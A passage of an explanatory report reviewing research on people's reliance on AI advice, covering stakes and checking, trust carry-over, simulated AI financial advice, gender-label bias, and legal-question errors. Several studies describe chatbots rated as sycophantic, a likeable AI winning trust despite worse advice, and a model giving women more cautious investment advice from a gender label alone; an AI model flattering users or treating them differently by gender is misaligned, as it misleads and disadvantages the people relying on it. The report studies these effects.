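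The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Accuracy was 46% for people without a chatbot and 32% for people whose chatbot gave wrong answers. The second group consulted it on about half of the puzzles, so consulting it may have lowered their accuracy on those puzzles by around 27 points, which is still a large effect.

### Saying "I don't know"

People who doubt an answer can also decide not to give one. In the film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues let participants leave any question unanswered at no cost. They deliberately used an AI model that almost always got these questions wrong. The next table shows the results of the study in which a reminder of the stakes accompanied every question. (The share of wrong answers is what remains after the other two.)

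| | No AI, nothing at stake | No AI, $0.10 at stake | AI available, nothing at stake | AI available, $0.10 at stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I don't know" or similar | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 32% | 87% | 76% |

When money was at stake, people with access to the AI gave more right answers and said more often that they didn't know, but they still did much worse than people without it. Their average loss over six questions works out to about 36 cents, compared with three cents for people without the AI.

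Stakes also led people to ask the AI about fewer questions, 4.5 of the six instead of 5.3. This made sense because the AI was usually wrong, but people decided before seeing its answers, so they weren't selectively avoiding the wrong ones. When the last study showed the AI's answer automatically, stakes still raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%, so people must also have rejected more answers after seeing them.

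Confidence helps explain why so few people said "I don't know". In the one study that measured it, when nothing was at stake, people rated their confidence at an average of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. With money at stake, the averages were 38 without AI and 74 with it.

The payments worked like the tests that subtract wrong answers from right ones, so someone who was 74% confident had good reason to answer. For "I don't know" to be the better choice at that confidence, the penalty would have to be almost three times the reward. People may therefore have taken the penalty seriously but badly misjudged their chances of being right.

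How visible the stakes were may matter too. In an earlier study, Marcoccia and colleagues explained the payment only once, at the start, and "I don't know" answers among people with AI rose only from 1% to 2%. The reminders may explain the larger rise in the table, but the earlier study, unlike the later one, also asked about confidence after every question, which may have encouraged guessing. People using an assistant often get no reminder, so someone who asks how long they have to appeal against a dismissal has to notice for themselves that the answer could decide their case.

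### An experiment with the opposite result

Johnson asked people to diagnose creatures built from eight blocks, using pictures that the instructions called X-rays. A creature was ill if it had at least two symptoms of an invented disease. Participants judged 40 pictures alone, then judged them again with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them.

For the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive. Participants could earn a £4.50 bonus, but it would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. For the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, the bonus was £1.50 and the target was 75%. (Johnson gave everyone £4.50 in the end.)

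Johnson expected higher stakes to make people more accurate and less reliant on wrong advice. The high-stakes group took longer over each picture when they had the AI's help, but they were no more accurate overall. They also made more mistakes on the pictures that the AI got wrong, with a median correct-refusal rate of 33%, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, although this difference was not quite statistically significant.

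This result is weak evidence. The groups had only 28 and 24 people, and each person's correct-refusal rate depends on the few pictures that they first judged correctly and the AI got wrong. The high-stakes group's 90% target was also harder to reach, which may have added pressure apart from the size of the bonus or the severity of the disease. When Johnson asked how important the diagnoses were, the median answer in both groups was five out of five, so it isn't clear that the high-stakes group felt more was at stake.

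Johnson also reports that people in the high-stakes group increasingly deferred to wrong advice the longer they took. The published model supports a weaker conclusion, that extra time stopped helping in this group but doesn't seem to have done harm. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were much more likely to keep a right answer when the AI disagreed. Taking one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) longer roughly tripled the odds. In the high-stakes group, the same increase left the odds almost unchanged.

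### Why might the results differ?

One possible reason is that effort helps more on some tasks than on others. Someone who doubts the AI's route through the maze can trace it, and someone who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices. But people who have only just learned what a sick creature looks like may not judge a picture any better after looking at it for another 20 seconds. Johnson suggests that the task's complexity made it hard for people to confirm their own judgements. Under the checking rule, higher stakes increase the loss from an error, but a check that rarely catches errors is still worth little.

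This can't be the whole explanation, because higher stakes also improved accuracy on questions about details in films, which people can't easily check by thinking harder. But people without the AI answered more than a quarter of those questions correctly from memory, which was better than the AI did, so participants could improve just by using it less.

The studies also differed in feedback. Shaw and Nave's motivated group learned after every puzzle whether they had been right, so they could notice that the chatbot was unreliable. Johnson's participants saw the correct diagnoses only while practising. Feedback on investment decisions is slow, so they are more like Johnson's task in this respect. Most people are also no better at judging a fund than at diagnosing the block creatures in that task.

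Fear of making a mistake could also push people towards the AI. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may defer to it partly because doing so spreads the responsibility. A person who overrules the AI and gets it wrong has only themselves to blame. Johnson didn't test this explanation, but it would fit the finding that the high-stakes group accepted more of the AI's wrong answers than the other group, though both reported similar trust in it.

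What people are paid for also matters. Holstein and colleagues kept the maximum pay the same but changed how people could earn it. They asked 180 participants to identify objects in distorted photos. Participants could accept an AI's suggestion or take time to solve the problem themselves. One group earned £0.06 for every right answer. Another earned £0.03 for a right answer and £0.03 more if they had chosen to solve it themselves.

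The bonus for independence cut acceptance of the AI's suggestions from 51% to 13%. Acceptance fell most on photos where the AI did better than people, from 73% to 30%, compared with a fall from 22% to 15% on photos where people did better. People often chose to solve the problem themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway. Overall accuracy fell from 64% to 63%.

A third group could earn a £0.06 bonus for solving a problem alone, but only when the AI's confidence was low. Their accuracy rose slightly, to 65%. For someone with a pension to protect, knowing which of the assistant's answers to doubt may be more useful than a general resolve to think for themselves.

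### Do people avoid algorithms when an error would be serious?

People can also respond to higher stakes by turning to a human instead. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 German students to imagine running a business that offered a service. The students chose between an algorithm with a 70% chance of success and human experts with a 60% chance. They knew these odds and earned €4 if the service succeeded.

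Each student saw one of six services. When an error could be serious, such as in driving cars, reading medical scans or assessing criminal cases, 51% of students chose the algorithm. When an error would be trivial, such as in matching dating partners, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather, 71% chose it. With these choices, the serious services would succeed about 65% of the time on average, compared with 70% if everyone had chosen the algorithm. Filiz and colleagues call this "the tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people were most likely to choose the worse option where failure would do the most harm.

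The students' own money doesn't explain the difference. Choosing the human experts cost them €0.40 on average for every service, so the serious cases raised only the imagined harm to other people. But the services also differed in other ways. Some students may believe that a person should assess criminal cases, regardless of which option is more likely to be right. The students also rated the seriousness of choosing recipes at 7.9 out of 10, not far below criminal cases at 8.7, which suggests that the labels "serious" and "trivial" are rather rough. Filiz and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting results on whether the size of the consequences matters.

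This experiment was run in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and was about specialised programs. Attitudes to chatbots may be warmer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real-money donation decision after talking to a chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree with them.

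Despite these ratings, donations didn't differ between the three groups. The advisers may have led some people to give more and others to give less, or people may already have known what they wanted to give. A donation depends on the giver's values, so there is no correct amount for an adviser to recommend. The same is true of some parts of a financial decision, such as how much risk a person is willing to bear. Experiments with quiz questions may therefore exaggerate how much an assistant would sway people on such questions of value.

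### From cents to life savings

Apart from the lottery, the largest bonus for a single answer in the first table was 50 cents, or two and a half minutes' pay at $12 an hour. In the film experiments, a right answer earned 20 cents more than a wrong one, or one minute's pay. Someone who thought their answer had a 26% chance of being wrong would have had reason to spend only about 16 seconds checking it, even if the check was certain to correct any error. Many participants who didn't check may have thought it wasn't worth their time.

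A possible loss of $20,000 could justify days of reading and a paid adviser. People probably check more when they could lose that much, so these experiments likely underestimate how much they check major decisions. Participants also had little chance to use the best checks, such as reading a fund's documents or sleeping on the decision.

Small sums can still matter within an experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues paid a base fee of only £0.30, so six wrong answers would cost participants more than the fee. But losing £0.30 would not frighten anyone, whereas people deciding about their savings may be frightened or under pressure from relatives. If fear makes people defer, as Johnson suggests, they might also rely more on a bad answer when the stakes are very high. These experiments cannot show whether extra checking or extra fear would have the larger effect. Studies in which people choose real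 portfolios are closer to such decisions, but they rarely put a person's life savings at risk.

People making major decisions may also have to hurry, for example because of a legal deadline. In another study, Shaw and Nave gave half of the participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%, but people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about three-quarters of the time with or without the limit. For people who used the chatbot regularly, its correct advice more than made up for the lost time. Good advice therefore becomes more valuable under a deadline, even though people have less chance to check it.

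### Does trust earned on lookups carry over?

In most of these experiments, people were using the AI for the first time, whereas someone at home may ask an assistant about a pension after getting hundreds of good answers about recipes and train times.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied how people's experience with an AI on one kind of task affects what they expect from it on another. In the study, 240 US adults looked for grammar errors, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, with help from the same simulated AI. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten questions, and the order of the tasks varied.

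For each question, people chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the right answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. They let the AI answer more often when they believed it was more accurate, and less often when they were more confident in their own ability.

People carried their view of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Those who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about three points higher, or four in a simpler analysis. The AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's expectations for the next when the analysis left out their earlier estimates. A tendency among some people to give higher ratings to everything could explain the first result, but it can't easily explain the second because the order of the tasks was random.

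Biswas and colleagues seem too strict when they call this carry-over irrational on the grounds that the tasks were unrelated. An AI system that does one thing well is somewhat more likely to do another well, so experience with one task is some evidence about the next. People also partly distinguished between the tasks, raising their expectations for trips and pictures relative to grammar. The danger is that they give the old evidence too much weight when the new task is very different.

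In the earlier investment example, paying $300 to check the advice was worthwhile if the advice was wrong more than 3% of the time. Suppose a long run of good lookups raises someone's estimate of the assistant's accuracy by 20 points. If the effect is the same size as in the experiment, they will expect its investment advice to be right about six points more often. Someone who would otherwise have expected the advice to be wrong 8% of the time will now expect 2% and skip the check, although the advice is no better. The effect may be smaller for people whose expectations are already high. The experiment also didn't vary the stakes, so it can't show whether people would discount their experience with easy questions when they face a serious one.

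People were slow to correct their expectations in response to new evidence. After each answer, they changed their estimates by about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Conditions for learning were unusually good, since they saw the right answer every time. Without such quick feedback, someone could still hold the expectations they formed from lookups well after making a decision about their pension.

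Carry-over can also make people too sceptical. Someone who has caught an assistant giving outdated prices may dismiss its explanation of a pension rule, even if it explains such rules well. If they never ask about pensions again, they won't find out they were wrong.

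## How good is AI advice about money, and do people follow it?

In a large 2026 simulation, following an assistant's advice every year would have moved most people closer to what economists recommend. The advice also had clear weaknesses, especially after a job loss, and it varied with who asked. In experiments, people usually move partway towards AI advice on investing, whether or not it is sound.

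### A simulated lifetime of following the advice

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) used questions from ordinary people rather than experts. The researchers had about 1,000 US adults each write three messages to an assistant: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year and one asking how to invest. Most messages were short and vague. The descriptions of finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

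The researchers then simulated 1,000 working lives with realistic pay, job losses, taxes and market returns. Everyone started at 22 with no savings, retired at 65 and died by 90. For each simulated year, a program picked a message written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment, and replaced its numbers with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 replied with advice, and a smaller model turned the reply into dollar amounts. The simulated person followed those amounts exactly, and random events then determined their pay, job and investment returns for the next year.

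One simulated 26-year-old earned $68,810 and had $24,380 saved. The message to GPT-5.2 came from someone who wanted to go out more without sacrificing their savings. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, automatic investing of 15% to 25% of pay and a separate account for fun. The smaller model converted this advice into $44,378 of spending, $12,445 for diversified stock funds and $5,400 for safer savings.

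### What the advice got right

The table compares what the survey respondents were already doing with what happened to simulated people who followed the advice every year.

| | Survey respondents | Simulated followers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than $10,000 in savings and investments | More than 20% of every age group | Almost nobody after 30 |
| Own any stocks | About two-thirds | Nearly everyone |
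| Average share of savings in stocks | About 30% | About 65%, falling after age 45 |

Most of the stock money went into diversified funds, which spread it across many companies. By retirement, about a third of the simulated people also held individual stocks and half held assets such as gold or crypto, but usually as only 2% to 3% of their savings. GPT-5.2's replies often covered useful subjects that people had left out. For example, 84% of the replies mentioned keeping money within easy reach, compared with only 6% of respondents.

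A single round of advice would have achieved much less, raising the share of people who own stocks by 5 to 10 percentage points and the average share of savings held in stocks by about 5 points. Even with good advice, someone with $2,000 can't build a large emergency fund in a year.

### What it got wrong

The most worrying weakness appeared after a simulated job loss. Income fell by about half, and the advice led people to cut their spending by about the same proportion, even when they had plenty of savings. Suppose someone with $50,000 in savings normally spends $48,000 a year, and their income drops from $60,000 to $30,000. Halving their spending would leave them living on $24,000 and still adding to their savings. They could instead spend $45,000 and take the missing $15,000 from savings, which is partly what an emergency fund is for. Some caution is reasonable because nobody knows how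 long unemployment will last, but spending barely fell in the economists' model, which allowed for that risk.

The advice also neglected *rebalancing*, which means selling some of whatever has grown fastest to restore the intended mix. GPT-5.2 usually told people where to put new savings without suggesting changes to their existing investments. Suppose someone chooses to hold 60% in stocks, with $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds. If the stocks rise by half and the bonds don't change, stocks become 69% of the total, and the person is taking more risk than they chose. Moving $12,000 from stocks to bonds would bring stocks back to 60%.

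The AI's advice also relied heavily on round numbers and rules of thumb. In 31% of cases, the recommended saving rate was a multiple of 10%. More than 98% of recommended withdrawals in retirement were 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule. Under the economists' model, spending faster was better, because people who followed the AI's advice would often die with a lot of money left. But the model assumed that nobody lives past 90, and retirees who might live longer have more reason to spend slowly.

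The advice favoured saving so strongly that, in the model, it made sense only if people valued spending next year more than the same spending today. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that such advice may still be defensible because people often save less than advisers tell them to, so a target that is too high may lead them to save about the right amount.

The researchers fixed some of these problems with a detailed prompt that gave the person's full finances, stated assumptions about taxes and returns, and asked for professional life-cycle planning. The assistant then recommended smaller spending cuts after a job loss and used fewer round numbers, but it still rarely recommended rebalancing. A typical survey question contained much less information. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* gives the example "Where should I invest starting with $50 and consistently adding $25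 a month after?"

The researchers repeated the main tests with Gemini 3 Flash, from the same generation as GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a later OpenAI model. Both had much the same strengths and weaknesses as GPT-5.2. Newer models may do better, but the result for GPT-5.6 Terra suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily rebalance people's portfolios.

The method probably understates the quality of advice in a long conversation, because GPT-5.2 had to answer in at most 200 words and couldn't ask follow-up questions. But the method covered only spending, saving and investing. The simulated people couldn't borrow, even though "debt" was one of the most common words in people's messages, so the results provide little evidence about whether an assistant would help someone with a large credit-card balance.

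### Why different people got different advice

To see how much the results depended on who was asking, the researchers reran the simulation with messages from one group at a time. They kept everything else the same, including each simulated person's luck.

| Messages from | Compared with messages from | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | Men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | Less in stocks |
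| People who missed at least one of five financial-knowledge questions | People who got all five right | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | Less in stocks |
| People who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | Lower saving |

The gender gap could arise because women and men ask different things, or because GPT-5.2 treats them differently when they ask the same thing. To separate these causes, the researchers randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each of the 83% of messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender.

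The recommended share in diversified stock funds in a given year was 0.96 percentage points lower when a woman had written the message, regardless of its label. Adding the label "I am a woman" lowered the share by another 0.54 points, whoever the writer was. So about two-thirds of the 1.5-point difference came from what people wrote, and one-third came from the model's response to the label. Vereckey applies this split to the gap in wealth, but it describes one year's investment advice. The researchers warn that their experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributes to the lifetime gap.

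Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, while women wrote more about debt and safe places to keep cash. A cautious answer may suit a woman who asks about savings certificates because she dislikes risk, but if she asks because nobody has ever explained stock funds to her, that answer won't teach her about them. The model can't always identify her reason.

The effect of the gender label is harder to defend, because the rest of the message was identical. Gender might be a weak clue to someone's job security or willingness to take risks, but the assistant could ask about those directly. Women also live longer on average, which could justify holding more in stocks rather than less.

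The gap is still small compared with the effect of following the advice. Over a working life, the advice put women's average share in stocks 2.9 percentage points below men's, but it raised the average for everyone from about 30% to 65%. People with less in stocks also take less risk, so the $60,000 isn't a pure loss.

Similar labels for race made almost no difference. Developers may have trained their models to ignore explicit statements of race, so the models could still respond to names, dialect or other hints.

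### Seven assistants and the same questions

In another 2026 test, Swarn Chatterjee and two colleagues gave three invented cases to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, changing only the person's race and gender. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes the results, which appeared in the *Journal of Financial Planning*.

The first case was a 30-year-old earning $100,000 with a non-working spouse, two children and no mortgage. Claude recommended a $37,500 emergency fund regardless of race or gender, about $10,000 more than the other assistants' average. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger funds for women and African Americans than for men and white people. When the person had $300,000 to invest, Meta AI gave women safer portfolios, DeepSeek told African Americans to hold no cash, and Gemini suggested seeing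 a professional.

Chatterjee thinks the larger emergency funds may reflect an assumption that some people would take longer to find another job. That assumption could be true on average but wrong for a tenured teacher.

But the disagreement between assistants is less alarming than it looks. A common rule is to keep three to six months' expenses in reserve. If this family spends $75,000 a year, that means $18,750 to $37,500, a range that includes both Claude's figure and the average of the others. The researchers judged the advice sound overall.

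Some of the differences may also be due to chance. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same message five times, the recommended share in stocks typically varied by about 6.5 percentage points (one standard deviation), more than four times the difference they found between women and men in a single year. A person who asks only once cannot see this variation.

### Why is money advice harder to judge than a fact?

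All seven assistants recommended withdrawing 4% of savings a year in retirement. The University of Georgia account treats this as agreement with traditional planning advice, while Choukhmane and colleagues treat GPT-5.2's close adherence to the same rule as a flaw. Both views are reasonable, because whether 4% is right depends on the retiree. Someone who dreads running out of money should spend more slowly than someone who wants to travel while healthy.

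An answer can also be wrong for the person asking because their question left out a relevant detail. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* gives the hypothetical example of Suzy, a recently retired 63-year-old who asks a chatbot when to start taking her Social Security pension. It tells her to claim now, but her spouse is younger and in poor health, which could change the best choice. Checking the facts in the answer wouldn't reveal the problem, as with the pension guarantee in the earlier example.

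People can leave out important details because they don't know the details matter or because they are embarrassed. Assistants may have an advantage when the problem is embarrassment. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research in which people rated human advisers as more competent than AI ones but were reluctant to tell an adviser about frivolous spending. An assistant may give better advice than an expert if someone tells only the assistant about their shopping debts.

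Luck also makes results a poor guide to the quality of advice. Suppose a stock fund returns an average of five percentage points a year more than a savings account, with a standard deviation of 18 points from year to year. Its average return would still be lower than the account's in about 39% of single years and 11% of 20-year periods. Someone who sensibly chose the fund might therefore think for 20 years that they had been badly advised, and someone who put everything into one company's shares might get rich despite the risk.

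A simulation avoids this problem by averaging over many simulated lives, but it has to assume how markets behave and what people want. It can show that GPT-5.2's advice is usually sensible, but not how likely the advice is to be wrong for a particular person, which the checking rule requires.

### Compared with what?

For many people, the alternative to an assistant's advice is no advice. The survey respondents' own choices show how people can fare without it, though some respondents presumably had advisers. A third owned no stocks, and many had almost nothing saved. For people in that position, the broad principles matter much more than the finer points that GPT-5.2 missed, such as rebalancing, which matters only to people who already have investments.

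Human advisers can ask better questions, notice what a client leaves out and talk the client out of selling everything in a crash. They may also have legal duties to the client. But an adviser who charges a yearly percentage can cost far more than the $300 hour in the earlier investment example. An extra 1% a year on $50,000, like the fund's fee in that example, could cost the investor more than $20,000 over 20 years. To be worth the fee, the adviser has to improve the client's decisions enough to make up at least that much.

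Human advisers make mistakes too. In their review of earlier research, Choukhmane and colleagues cite evidence of low-quality advice, conflicts of interest and misconduct. In one study they cite, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero found that many Canadian advisers chased past returns and chose expensive funds for their own savings as well as their clients'. These advisers sincerely believed in their bad advice. Other studies found that human advisers also treat men and women differently, and *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that advisers do little to tailor portfolios to the client.

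An adviser who earns commission has a reason to recommend one fund over another. AI assistants may also favor particular funds. GPT-5.2 named a Vanguard product in 7% of its replies, although very few people had mentioned a specific fund. That may only be because Vanguard's cheap funds appear often in its training text. If developers started earning money from such recommendations, their assistants' advice would carry the same conflict of interest as a commissioned adviser's.

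Direct comparisons between assistants and advisers are scarce, and they tend to involve small samples or interested parties. Kiplinger's *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did* gave chatbots and certified planners the same invented cases and found that the chatbots' advice was often sound in theory but missed human context and emotions. *Got Money Questions?* (Jain, 2026) reports that people who worked with certified financial planners received more comprehensive planning, and that using AI didn't reduce financial anxiety. The organisation that certifies those planners posted this summary on its website. The planning finding also describes the service people received, not their financial results, and people who can afford a planner differ from those who can't.

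Taha Choukhmane told Vereckey that an assistant could help people carry out the plan of a human adviser they see only twice a year. Simpler products can also carry out part of a plan. A target-date fund, for example, holds a diversified mix of investments, rebalances it and reduces the share in stocks as retirement approaches, so its owner doesn't need an assistant or an adviser to prompt those changes.

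### How far do people follow it?

The simulation assumed that people would follow the advice exactly. To test whether they do, Choi and colleagues recruited 400 South Korean employees, aged 35 to 55, whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. Participants divided an imaginary pension pot among 11 products, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their allocation. A small bonus depended on how their final choices performed in a simulated market.

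Half the participants saw an aggressive recommendation, and half saw a conservative one. Some of the figures below are calculated from the products' published details.

| | Aggressive advice | Conservative advice | Share of the difference that reached final portfolios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected yearly return | 6.0% | 2.9% | 39% |
| Yearly volatility (standard deviation) | 9.6% | 3.3% | 34% |
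| Money in high-risk products | 60% | 20% | 34% |
| Return per unit of risk | 0.54 | 0.61 | None detected |

Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. The researchers scored each final portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1, and the two groups' average scores differed by 0.37.

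"Return per unit of risk" is a portfolio's return above that of the safest product, divided by its volatility. The advice therefore changed how much risk people took without detectably changing their return per unit of risk. But the two recommendations were already close on this measure, and which one looks better depends on an assumption about how closely the products' prices move together. The experiment also compared two kinds of advice rather than advice with no advice, so it doesn't show that AI advice fails to improve portfolios.

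Most people partly followed the AI's advice. About 81% changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance on average. A short explanation of the reasoning made no detectable difference.

It is reasonable to follow investment advice halfway, which isn't possible with a fact. Someone with 20% in stocks who is advised to hold 60% can choose 40%, which gives them some of the benefit if the advice is good and limits the damage if it is bad. They can also move again next year. A person who closed 41% of the remaining gap between their current and recommended share every year (the average in the experiment, including people who changed nothing) would have closed about 80% of the original gap after three years.

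Overconfidence may have led some people to rely too little on the advice. After making their choices, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's recommendation. Only 3% were right. Those who were wrong moved about 14% of the way towards the advice, compared with 26% for everyone else. But they may have formed this belief afterwards to justify their choice.

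The recommendations came from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in spring 2024, so they are weak evidence of how good AI advice is today. The findings about people are probably less dated, because participants knew only that "an AI system" had made the recommendation. These findings suggest that the choice of assistant can affect how much risk someone takes with their pension. The risk could also vary with the same assistant, since GPT-4o gave its most common answer only 16 times when the researchers asked it for a portfolio 100 times.

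### Do people follow bad advice less?

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) describes an experiment for the Ontario Securities Commission, which regulates investing in the Canadian province. In the experiment, 7,771 adults decided how to divide an imaginary $20,000 among stocks, cash, and bonds or similar investments. Most first received a suggestion from a human, a human using an AI tool, or an AI. Some suggestions suited the person's age, plans and attitude to risk, and others clearly didn't.

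People followed the AI's advice about as closely as the human's. They followed Alex's advice slightly more closely when Alex had an AI tool, but the difference could have been chance.

The table shows the percentage of the money that people put in stocks, depending on the advice they received.

| Type of investor | No advice | Sound advice | After sound advice | Unsound advice | After unsound advice |
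| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | 57% | 80% | 63% | 15% | 50% |
| Balanced | 41% | 60% | 47% | 20% | 35% |
| Conservative | 35% | 20% | 28% | 75% | 45% |

The researchers emphasise that people ended up much closer to sound suggestions than to unsound ones, with 74% less deviation by the study's measure. This doesn't necessarily mean people could tell good advice from bad, because the sound suggestions were also much closer to what people chose without advice.

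Compared with the group that got no advice, sound suggestions moved people by six or seven percentage points, and unsound ones moved them by six to ten. Conservative investors put about $2,000 more into stocks after unsound advice than they would have on their own. People did show some resistance, because unsound suggestions asked for bigger changes and people made a smaller part of them. They just didn't resist enough to avoid being led in the wrong direction. (The people who received sound advice took part about three months earlier than the others, so small differences between the groups mean little.)

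The money was imaginary, and participants couldn't look anything up or ask Kai a question. With real savings, people might check more, as they did when the stakes rose in some of the small-bonus experiments. Still, about one in ten participants said they had used an AI application for financial information in the past year, and more than 90% of those said it had influenced their decisions at least moderately. The researchers later say that 29% of Canadians are such users, but that figure applies only to the third of participants who had used any AI application.

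### Can a chatbot correct a mistaken belief?

Good advice may not help someone who is sure it's wrong. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's minds about common misconceptions, such as the belief that past performance reliably predicts future returns. Participants rated their agreement with ten such statements from −100 to 100, then focused on the one they agreed with most.

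The main comparison had 721 people in four groups. The first group talked to a version of GPT-4o that was given arguments from finance professors and told to correct the misconception. The second talked to a chatbot told only to discuss the misconception. The third wrote down why they held the belief, and the fourth did an unrelated task.

The correcting chatbot reduced agreement with the misconception by about 49 points more than the unrelated task did. In an earlier experiment, a similar effect was still visible ten days later. The chatbot without instructions to correct made no difference on average, but agreement rose by at least five points for 27.6% of the people who used it, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task.

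Ross and colleagues conclude that a chatbot needs an explicit aim to correct people. Their comparison doesn't quite show this, because only the correcting chatbot had the professors' arguments and held a conversation of several turns. Either could explain part of its success. The researchers also excluded 24% of the people assigned to it, mostly for reasons such as too few relevant messages, but only 1% of those assigned to the other chatbot. Even if the correcting chatbot had done nothing for the people they excluded, though, the average reduction would still have been about 37 points.

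The failure of the neutral chatbot may reflect the limits of GPT-4o more than those of current assistants. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate the same statements five times, it sometimes agreed with a misconception and sometimes disagreed. A model this inconsistent can't be expected to challenge a user's misconceptions. GPT-5.2 recommended diversified funds even to people who hadn't asked about them, which suggests that later models apply standard principles more consistently. But recommending a good fund is easier than telling someone that their theory about the stock market is false.

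In a third experiment, corrections that used simple explanations worked much less well on people who considered themselves financially sophisticated, and those people rated the chatbot as less competent. They may have rejected a good argument because it sounded too basic.

### The likeable adviser

People may also judge an adviser by its manner rather than its advice. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, had 64 people in a laboratory play fictional investors, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. The AI asked what the investor wanted, then discussed companies one at a time. Participants rated each company, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with a financial expert's.

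The AI often worked out what people wanted as well as a human adviser did, though it struggled when their wishes conflicted. When it got their preferences wrong, its advice had little influence or even steered them towards unsuitable companies. Misunderstanding the client can therefore do more harm than knowing too little about finance.

Participants who compared two versions of the AI with different personalities preferred the extroverted one, were more satisfied with it and felt more emotional trust in it, although its advice was worse. The researchers had also told this version to be low in conscientiousness, which might explain the worse advice. Participants had no money of their own at risk, so they had more reason to enjoy the conversation than to worry about the quality of the advice. Even so, the result resembles the earlier finding that a warm tone made people agree more with a chatbot's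 wrong answers, so enjoying a conversation with an AI about a pension is weak evidence that its advice is good.

### How much money have people lost?

Surveys of people who say they lost money by following AI advice can't show whether the advice helped or hurt without a comparison to similar people who didn't use AI. Most people have some investments that fall, whoever advised them. Suppose 20% of people who used AI for investing say they lost at least $100. If 25% of similar people who didn't use AI lost as much, the AI users did better.

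The survey's timing also affects its results. US stocks have fallen in roughly one calendar year in four, so a survey after a bad year will find many more losses than one after a good year, even if the advice was equally sensible. A survey that asks only about losses also misses any gains. Someone who lost $200 on a share but gained $3,000 by moving their savings to a better account could truthfully report losing money on AI advice.

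FA Magazine (2025) reports that the research firm Censuswide surveyed 2,000 Americans for Pearl.com about AI advice. Pearl.com says its own service is 55% more accurate than generative AI alone on professional questions, so it benefits when people think ordinary chatbots are dangerous. That doesn't make the survey answers false, but it is a reason to look closely at the wording and at what the survey left out.

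Such surveys can also miss harm. People may not discover a tax mistake for years, and may never notice that a plan was too cautious. Someone who left their savings in cash for 20 years on an assistant's advice could see the same balance on every statement and report no loss.

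## How do legal questions compare, and who bears the loss from bad advice?

Legal decisions are often harder to undo than investment decisions. Someone who doubts an assistant's investment advice can follow part of it and change course next year, but a person who misses the deadline for a legal claim usually loses the claim, and a signed settlement is very hard to reopen. There may also be an opponent who benefits from any mistake. Some legal errors are easy to catch, though, such as a citation to a court case that doesn't exist, because anyone can look up the case.

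### What do assistants get wrong about the law?

Recent tests are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes assistants make than of how often they make them. In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? reported putting 40 everyday questions to six AI tools, on subjects including law, consumer rights and money. Experts scored the answers for accuracy, clarity, relevance, usefulness and ethical responsibility. TechRound gives overall scores ranging from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%. These scores combine every subject and quality, so they don't measure accuracy on legal questions alone, and the models are now a year old. The tools sometimes didn't mention that legal rules differ between parts of the UK, according to UKTN (2025).

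The language of a question can also lead an assistant to the wrong country's law. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that chatbots guess whose rules a person means partly from the language they write in. The answer can be fluent and plausible even when the guess is wrong. For example, someone who rents a flat in Leeds and asks about it in Polish might get an accurate account of Polish tenancy law, although English law applies.

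An assistant that is wrong about which state's rules apply can also get a filing deadline wrong. In the US, a worker who wants to sue an employer for discrimination under federal law must usually file a charge with a government agency first. The deadline is generally 180 days, or 300 days if a state or local agency enforces a similar law. A worker who is told 180 days but has 300 would only file sooner than necessary, while one who is told 300 but has 180 could lose the claim before anyone considers its merits.

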